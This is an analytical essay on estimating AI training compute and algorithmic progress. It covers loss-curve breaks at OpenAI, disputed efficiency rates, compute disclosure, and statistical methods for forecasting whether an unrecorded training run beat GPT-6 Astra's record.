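The formula suggests that the years before 2026 were unusually slow. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had grown fourfold a year, a slope 7.1 times as steep would mean growth of almost 20,000-fold a year since February, which is far too fast to be believable. If it had grown only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 18-fold, which larger runs and better methods could plausibly have produced together.

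gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation along these lines and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had far more chips than its last big run had used. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw reckons that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, which leaves time for further scale-ups if the largest runs take three or four months each.

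This is probably the best explanation so far. It fits the pause in pretraining around GPT-5, the 4.5-fold growth of OpenAI's chip fleet during 2025, and the loss data for individual models. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So OpenAI had already reached about GPT-5.5's loss in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, a large model for its time, and then released models with higher loss. Part of the steep fall in 2026 was a return to that level. A trend line fitted only to models that set a new low would have fallen faster before the break, which would make the break smaller.

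But gw's account includes both larger runs and better methods and doesn't separate their contributions. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have about the same loss, so the ratio of their pretraining compute is the efficiency gain between them. Public figures don't settle that ratio, because GPT-4.5 has two conflicting estimates and GPT-5.5 has no adequate one. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its largest run implies only that GPT-5.5 used less compute than Astra. The table treats the GPT-4.5 estimates as pretraining compute.

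| If GPT-5.5's pretraining took | Efficiency gain if GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Efficiency gain if GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.2x | 10.5x |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1x | 3.5x |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.3x | 1.1x |

OpenAI's pretraining methods became ten times as efficient, stayed the same or got worse, depending on the table row. Raschka wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would mostly separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

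Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to the view that the break was mainly specific to OpenAI. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

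### Why loss and capabilities disagree

If base models had suddenly begun to improve several times as fast, benchmark scores should show a similar break. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, nor METR's own index shows one at that point.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem before answering. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their performance came from that skill and how much from lower loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

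There is good evidence that models can become more capable with little change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise found that large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable with almost no change in loss.

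One compute total per model would therefore not be enough to separate the causes of progress. Epoch AI's figures are meant to cover pretraining and post-training together, while the loss depends only on pretraining. If post-training takes a growing share of compute, dividing a fall in loss by the growth in total compute would make pretraining methods look worse than they are.

### Estimates of how fast methods improve

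The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses an example with invented numbers to show how a company would probably calculate it. The company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It knows from smaller runs how performance improves with compute under the 2025 methods, and calculates that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain from better methods is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about threefold.

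If an outsider has only an estimate of the second run's compute, any error in it carries over fully to the estimate of how much the methods improved. If the 2026 model actually took 10^26 FLOP, the methods didn't improve, and if it took 10^25, they improved tenfold. Both values are within or very close to the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for error in its most reliable estimates.

The answer also depends on scale, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. He therefore suggests a second calculation, in which the company trains a model with 2026 methods but only 2025's compute. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold rather than threefold. This calculation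 is the relevant one for predicting how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing. Davidson wants companies to publish the data for it, because only they have the scaling curves.

Published estimates vary widely:

| Estimate | Period | Compute needed falls each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han's experiment, pretraining only | 2019–2025 | 1.9x |
| Earlier work on pretraining | 2012–2023 | About 3x |
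| Ho and colleagues | Published December 2025 | About 6x |
| "Catch-up" rate, median | 2023–2025 | 16x |
| "Catch-up" rate, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57x |

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided missing figures by training their own models. They paired public model recipes with public datasets from different years, trained each combination at several sizes, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient since 2019, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times per year.

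The experiment's drawback is its small scale, since GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is almost a hundred million times as large. Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that the main value of better model designs was to make very large runs possible. An experiment on small models can't measure that benefit. It also leaves out post-training and any methods that companies keep secret.

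*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 of the industry's models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. A model's chance of success on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Building the scale requires no compute figures, but the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year, depends on them.

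In their table of example models, GPT-5 has the highest capability score, 2.65, and o3 and Grok 4 tie for second at 2.51. Of these three models, Epoch AI's lists include a compute figure only for Grok 4, whose developer is known for using a great deal of compute.

That gap can greatly inflate estimates of how fast methods improve. Suppose a new model matches Grok 4 and o3 in July 2026 with 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, so comparing the new model with it implies that methods improved 50-fold in a year. But o3 reached the same level in April 2025, and Epoch AI believes that it took less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at most. Comparing the new model with o3 implies an improvement of at most sixfold in 15 months, or about fourfold a year. An analyst who uses only models with compute figures would leave out o3 and get the 50-fold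 estimate.

### The dispute over a 60-fold rate

The highest figure in the table, which its author rounds to 60-fold, measures "catch-up", the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This is different from progress at the frontier, where better methods raise the capability of the best model. Catch-up may be faster because developers can train small models on the output of larger ones and already know that the capability is achievable.

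The analysis used Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen levels of benchmark performance, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The fitted rates of decline in compute ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest rate was for the level whose line starts with Grok 3 in February 2025.

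One critic objected that the headline rate of 57-fold came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had supposedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any efficient developer that caught up with them would then seem to have made a breakthrough. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the rate fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main source of the rate, but still thought that the drop was large for two data points and that a method with such scattered results was unreliable.

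The missing models are a stronger objection than those two included ones. The author agreed that o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and had plausibly used less compute, so including a figure for o1 would have made that line less steep. The critic expected missing figures to make the overall rate too low rather than too high. Either error is possible, because omitting an efficient early model makes progress look too fast, while omitting an efficient late one makes it look too slow. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and that width seems about right.

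OpenAI's loss data are hard to reconcile with fast progress in pretraining. If pretraining methods had improved threefold a year, GPT-5.2 could have matched GPT-4's loss with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At sixfold a year, it would have needed only 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Llama 2-70B used. OpenAI is unlikely to have pretrained a flagship model with so little compute. The mismatch arises partly because the sixfold rate need not come from pretraining alone, and partly because developers train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more data than would minimize loss for the compute. That choice looks like a lack of progress when one measures only loss per FLOP.

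### Did better methods dominate?

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. His company, Anthropic, has the loss, compute and benchmark scores of every Claude model, so he is in a position to know. Outsiders have only the loss curve and the statement that most of the 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP, which is too little to check his claim.

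The claim depends heavily on the missing figures, because growth in compute and gains from better methods must combine to give the same total. Suppose effective compute, including post-training, grew 24-fold a year, from fourfold growth in compute and a sixfold efficiency gain from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, methods then account for 56% of the progress. If compute really grew only 2.1-fold, the gain from methods must have been 11-fold, and their share is 77%. If unrecorded runs were so large that compute grew eightfold, the gain from methods was threefold and their share is 35%. An analyst who underestimates the missing runs will therefore give too much credit to better methods, and vice versa.

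Even a correct split would not show how AI would progress without more chips. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better methods takes experiments. Some progress counted as algorithmic would have been impossible with less compute.

### Should companies publish their compute?

Bachler and his co-authors at Our World in Data argue that companies should have to publish the split between compute and better methods. They compare the present with the Industrial Revolution, when predicting what lay ahead required knowing whether output was growing because more people worked longer hours or because machines let each worker produce more. Longer hours have an obvious limit, as chips and power plants do, while growth from better methods could leave governments little time to react. They also argue that the companies should live up to their own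 statements. Altman said in September that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the public deserves to know what is going on.

Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's summary, objected that companies would count FLOP differently, and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new chip. His first point is correct, since companies could differ over number formats, post-training and teacher models. A reporting rule could settle most of these differences, and even without one, totals from a company that always counted the same way would show its own growth rate. Mowshowitz makes the same argument about loss, where he cares most about the path within one family of models. Lacker's second point matters for cost and speed, but it matters little for a count of operations, as long as the company states the number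 format.

A better objection is that a compute total is of limited use by itself. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Separating the effect of more compute from that of better methods would require each model's pretraining compute, post-training compute and loss, and ideally some of the smaller runs that Davidson asks for.

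Companies also have the most reason to keep the combination of loss and compute figures secret. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures alone give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. With the compute figures as well, a rival could calculate how efficient OpenAI's methods are and how much it would gain by copying them. Bachler and his co-authors see "no good reason" to withhold compute figures. That goes too far, but a company could reduce the risk by publishing them a year late.

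## How a forecaster should treat an unrecorded run

Until companies publish their compute totals, anyone who wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra's training run really was the largest has to estimate runs that have no figure. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. List the runs that probably happened but have no public compute figure.
2. Work out the most compute each could have used, given the developer's chips and time.
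3. Add any limits the developers have stated, such as "under 10^26 FLOP".
4. Give each run a probability distribution that respects those limits.
5. Calculate the answer, such as the chance that none of the runs beat the record.

Forecasters will mostly disagree about how many runs to list and how wide to make the distributions, and both choices can change the answer a lot.

### Listing the runs

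Epoch AI's database is a good place to start because Epoch AI says it should generally add major models within two weeks of release. The database's chart omits models that have no value to plot, so it is better to download the full table as a CSV file.

A forecaster has to find unreleased models in other sources. The loss charts of OpenAI and Anthropic include one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. It may not have taken more compute, though. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov suggests that even the strongest of the three Anthropic models may be a new pretraining run with better methods rather than a bigger model. Whether to list these four models depends on whether the claim covers all runs, as in "the largest run so far", or only released models.

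Two models on a list may also come from the same training run. Nesov thinks both companies probably continue pretraining existing models, and he guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, a forecaster should list the two as one entry, with the later version's total compute. Counting them separately would exaggerate the chance that some unrecorded run beat the record.

Some runs may be missing from every list. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta had many of the rest, but other organizations had plenty too. A run like Astra's needs the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s working together, which would be hard to hide, so a small allowance for an unknown developer is probably enough.

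### What the hardware allowed

The hardware method for estimating compute also gives an upper limit if the forecaster uses the largest number of chips and the longest run the developer could have managed.

Epoch AI gives ranges for five developers' chip counts. It estimates that the longest worthwhile run lasts 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The table gives two limits for each developer. The absolute ceiling assumes that the developer had the number of chips at the top of its range and used them all on one run for nine months at 50% utilisation. The working limit assumes that it used a quarter of the median number of chips for four months at 40% utilisation. Both limits assume sixteen-bit arithmetic, and eight-bit arithmetic would double them.

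| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (90% interval) | Absolute ceiling (FLOP) | Working limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 2.6 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.0 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 2.0 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 1.9 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
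| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 8.2 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^26 |

The absolute ceilings are nearly impossible to exceed but too high to be much use. Even SpaceXAI's is almost nine times Astra's estimate. The working limits are more useful, but they rest on a judgement about how much of its hardware a company would commit to one run. Astra's chips were equivalent to about 14% of what OpenAI had in December 2025, so assuming a quarter leaves some room. Under that assumption, every developer in the table except SpaceXAI could have exceeded Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, though Meta could have done so only narrowly.

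These limits are for December 2025 and are too low for runs from late 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic was also securing more compute. SpaceXAI has added data centres but rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A forecaster should therefore count the chips a developer uses rather than the chips it owns.

Hardware will soon do little to limit training runs of this size. Lee expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month, enough to match Astra's run in about six days.

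### Combining exact figures with limits

A forecaster who wants to fit one distribution to all the runs has to combine exact figures with statements such as "over 10^25 FLOP". The standard way is to ask how probable each piece of information would be if a given distribution were true. Let x be the logarithm of a run's compute, f the density of the distribution and F(c) the probability that a run is below c. Then:

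- a recorded run contributes the density at its value, f(x)
- a right-censored run, which took more than c, contributes 1 − F(c)
- a left-censored run, which took less than c, contributes F(c)

The likelihood is the product of all these terms:

L = Π f(x) × Π [1 − F(c)] × Π F(c),

with each product taken over the runs of that kind. The forecaster can choose the distribution that makes L largest, or multiply L by a prior. The centre of the distribution can also rise with the release date, in which case the same formula estimates a growth rate. If a recorded figure is only an estimate, f should be wider to allow for its error.

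Suppose a forecaster is choosing between two distributions for training compute, with medians of 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and that each has a 90% range extending a factor of 10 either side of its median. The probability that a model took over 10^25 FLOP is 87% under the first distribution and 98% under the second, so learning that it did hardly helps the forecaster choose. The probability that a model took under 10^26 FLOP is 69% under the first and 31% under the second, so learning this favours the lower median by 2.2 to 1. Four models known to be under 10^26 FLOP, if independent, favour it by about 24 to 1.

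Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models without identifying which ones, so a forecaster can include it in the likelihood only as a statement about the group. If the thirteen models are independent, the chance that at least seven are under 10^26 FLOP is 93% with the lower median and 7% with the higher, which gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of the lower median. The true odds are less extreme because several of the models probably share a base.

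A run with no recorded compute figure and no known upper or lower limit doesn't affect the choice of distribution if the figure is missing for reasons unrelated to the run's size. If size does affect whether the figure is missing, the run contributes the probability that a run drawn from the distribution would still have no figure. That probability depends partly on how long figures usually take to appear.

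### Measuring the reporting delay

The database doesn't record when a compute figure first appeared. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, each row has a "Last modified" date, but any edit to the row changes it. A forecaster can track when new figures appear by downloading the table every month and comparing the copies.

Epidemiologists arrange reports of this kind in a "reporting triangle", which *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* describes. Each row is the period in which cases occurred and each column is a delay. One corner is empty because those reports haven't had time to arrive. Here is an invented triangle for compute, with ten leading models released each quarter:

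| Released in | With a figure by the end of the quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Second quarter | 3 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Third quarter | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| Fourth quarter | 2 | – | – | – |

The latest copy shows 7, 6, 4 and 2 models with figures, which exaggerates the fall in disclosure because some figures arrive late. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that nobody has claimed for yet, and *Nowcast-It* adapts their methods to disease. In the simplest version, the forecaster works out how much the older rows grew and assumes that the newer ones will grow by the same factors. The first three rows grew from 9 figures to 15 over the first extra quarter, a factor of 1.67, and the first two grew from 11 to 13 over the next, a factor of 1.18. The fourth quarter should therefore end up with 2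 × 1.67 × 1.18, or about 3.9 figures, and the third with about 4.7. Disclosure did fall, but nearly two-fifths of the apparent fall was due to delay. Of the fourth quarter's eight blanks, about two should fill in later and six should stay blank.

This assumes that companies' disclosure habits haven't changed and that no figure arrives after the longest delay in the triangle. The second assumption is hard to check for recent cases because their delays are right-truncated, as *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* notes.

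A triangle also can't help with figures that will never arrive. *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts under heterogeneous reporting* simulates a case in which a quarter of outbreaks disappear before anyone reports them, and concludes that no method could recover them from the database. A compute forecaster at least knows that the models exist, but the triangle still gives no information about the size of runs whose figures are never recorded.

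A missing figure is not evidence of a run's size when large and small runs of that age are equally likely to lack one. This is nearly always true soon after release. Suppose 60% of small runs and 20% of large ones eventually get a figure, with the same delays. On release day, no run has a figure, so its absence is uninformative. Once a third of the eventual figures have arrived, 93% of large runs and 80% of small ones still lack one, so a large run is only about 1.2 times as likely as a small run to have no figure. When all the figures are in, it is twice as likely. If large runs were easier to estimate than small ones, a missing figure would instead suggest a small run.

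### Does the record stand? An illustrative calculation

This example treats Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP as the record and assumes eight unrecorded runs, each with a median estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a 90% range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The numbers for the unrecorded runs are illustrative, not estimates for real models.

On a logarithmic scale with base ten, a range of ±10x means a standard deviation of 1/1.645, or 0.61. The record is log(9.4/2) = 0.67 above the median, which is 1.11 standard deviations, so each run has about a 13% chance of exceeding it. If the runs are independent, the chance that none does is

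0.866^8 ≈ 0.31.

Each run probably fell short of the record, but there is a 69% chance that at least one beat it. The table shows how changing one or two assumptions affects that probability.

| Assumptions | Chance that a given run beats the record | Chance that the record stands |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs, ±10x | 13% | 31% |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Errors move together completely | 13% | 87% |
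| Range of ±31x | 23% | 12% |
| Four of the runs took under 10^26 FLOP | 13% for the other four | 56% |
| The eight models come from only three runs | 13% | 65% |
| No run can exceed 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 8% | 51% |
| Range of ±31x, but no run can exceed 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 10% | 44% |

The correlation between the errors matters most. If a forecaster guesses all eight figures from the same assumption about training efficiency, an error in that assumption will make them all too high or all too low. Nesov's estimates for Anthropic shared an assumption in this way, and one disclosure led him to cut several of them by a factor of four. But the runs also differ in ways that a shared assumption doesn't cover, such as how long each one lasted. A moderate correlation therefore seems more realistic than zero or perfect correlation, especially when several runs belong to the same company.

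Widening the range to ±31x makes a broken record much more likely, because it gives each run a substantial chance of being enormous, so a wider range is not necessarily the more modest choice. The hardware limit removes most of this effect. With a limit of 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, going from ±10x to ±31x lowers the probability of a broken record only from 51% to 44%. The limit is itself uncertain, so a careful forecaster would let the distribution fall off gradually around it instead of ending abruptly there.

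Stated limits help most when they name a model. Limits for four named runs out of eight rule out those four as record holders, whereas a limit for "most" of the eight doesn't show which runs could still hold the record. If thirteen runs were independent and had the same distribution, the existing record would have a 15% chance of standing. Learning that at least seven were under 10^26 FLOP would raise that chance only to 30%.

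The calculation so far treats the record as exact, but Astra's compute is also an estimate. A ±3x error in that estimate raises the chance that Astra's run was larger than all eight rivals' runs from 31% to 35%, and a ±10x error raises it to 40%. Each rival's chance of exceeding Astra also rises, to 16% and 22% respectively. Both chances can rise because all eight comparisons share the same error. If Astra used much more compute than estimated, its run would probably be larger than all eight. If it used much less, it would probably fall short of at least one, but that was already likely.

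These figures assume that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but it could be biased in either direction. Noise tends to inflate the highest estimate, and if Astra's is 1.4 times too high, with a ±3x error around the corrected value, the chance falls to 24%. But 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that OpenAI's Aidan Clark spoke of using over 100,000 GPUs for pretraining. If Epoch AI based its estimate on that run alone, post-training would add to the total compute.

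### Simpler methods and when they are good enough

In this example, a forecaster who ignored the missing figures would conclude that the record is certain to stand. Ignoring them is fine for a claim about the database, such as "the highest estimate", or when the missing figures could not exceed the record. A run from 2020 could not have exceeded 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, because nobody had the hardware. Ignoring missing figures for recent models from companies with a million chips is much harder to defend.

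A forecaster who fills in missing figures from a trend can get opposite answers depending on the value chosen. Setting each unrecorded run to its median of 2 × 10^26 FLOP makes the record certain to stand, the same result as ignoring those runs. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-3 would put a leading model at 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, and if the forecaster uses that value for each run, the record is certain to fall. Whether a record stands depends mostly on the spread of possible values for each run, which a single value leaves out.

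Trend values are more useful for a total or an average over many models, because errors in individual figures partly cancel. Even then, the forecaster should draw values at random around the trend and mark them as imputed.

A cautious analyst might give only bounds. If Astra's estimate is right, the record is at least 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the highest ceiling in the hardware table is about 32 times that. A range that wide is little help with a bet on 10^27 FLOP. But the analyst can use it to settle some questions, such as whether anyone has trained a model with 10^30 FLOP, without assuming the shape of a distribution. Bounds are also better when a legal duty depends on the answer, because a developer could reasonably object to a penalty based on someone else's prior.

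### What forecasting questions really ask

The RAND Forecasting Initiative question about a run of 10^27 FLOP is narrower than its title suggests, because a run can make the answer "yes" only if its developer or Epoch AI gives a figure for it.

With the eight illustrative runs, the chance that at least one used more than 10^27 FLOP is 66%. If each run has a 25% chance of getting an accurate figure in time, whatever its size, the chance that one of them makes the question resolve "yes" is only 22%. A forecaster who estimated compute well but ignored disclosure would put the chance of a "yes" far too high.

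Under two of the question's other rules, a late figure can leave forecasts unscored or void the question. If a model qualifies, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and forecasts made after that date don't count. So if Epoch AI raised its estimate for Astra by 7%, Astra would qualify and every forecast since early September 2026 would go unscored. If a model published before the question opened in September 2025 turned out to have passed 10^27 FLOP, the administrators would void the question.

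RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the December 2025 consensus as 81% for a US developer and 55% for a developer elsewhere. The 55% now looks too high, because pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from one of China's best-known developers, used only about a hundredth of the threshold compute. If a Chinese developer of open models did reach the threshold, the run might be easier to confirm than an American one, because these developers more often publish the inputs for an estimate.

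The forecasting site Metaculus has asked about the compute record in two ways. *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022) is better worded, because "estimated" makes clear that the answer will come from recorded runs. *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) covers every run, and nobody can observe them all.

The second question also shows how much a recorded answer can change. Metaculus gave the answer for the first date as 321,000 petaFLOPS-days (about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP) in one copy of the page and 13,500, about 24 times lower, in another. The larger number was probably a mistake, because the answer for the next date was 31,700 in both copies and a maximum "ever used" can't fall. Half of the forecast distribution was between about 7,700 and 37,300, so the forecasters were about right if the answer was 13,500 and badly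 wrong if it was 321,000.

A question that relies on a government to decide also risks being annulled. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters put the probability at 90% when Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump took office that day and revoked the executive order that had set up reporting at that threshold.

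One question on the prediction market Manifold is whether any media will report a training run in China above 10^26 FLOP before 2027. Its wording at least makes clear that the outcome depends on reports. Another Manifold market, on the first model to need Anthropic's third safety level, resolves on the first credible report of the model's training compute. First reports are a poor basis for resolving a market because they come before anyone has had time to correct them. Mollick's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have looked credible until Anthropic told him it was wrong.

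A good question should make clear whether it is about recorded runs or all runs. These versions would be better:

- *Recorded runs:* "What will be the highest training compute in Epoch AI's table of models, as downloaded on 1 June 2027, for any model published by 31 May 2027? All confidence labels count, and later revisions do not."
- *All runs:* "Did any model released by 31 May 2027 take at least 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, including post-training? Three named experts will judge on 1 June 2029. The answer is 'yes' if their median probability is above 90%, 'no' if it is below 10%, and otherwise the question is void."
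- *Disclosure:* "Of the twenty highest-scoring models released in 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, how many will have a compute figure in Epoch AI's table on 1 January 2028?"

The second version takes more work to run and may well end up void, but it is the only one of the three about the largest run itself. The third is useful alongside the first because it lets forecasters separate their views on compute from their views on secrecy. Each version should state how to treat number formats and the compute behind a teacher model. Asking for a number, or using a threshold well above the current record, avoids a result that depends on a 7% revision.

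When forecasting how many models exceed a compute threshold, the undercount from unrecorded runs can grow over time. Epoch AI warns that its projected counts probably miss more models as the frontier moves further past a threshold, because smaller models are less likely to qualify as notable or to have public documentation. A count of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2030 could therefore be far too low even if every leading developer had started publishing its compute totals.
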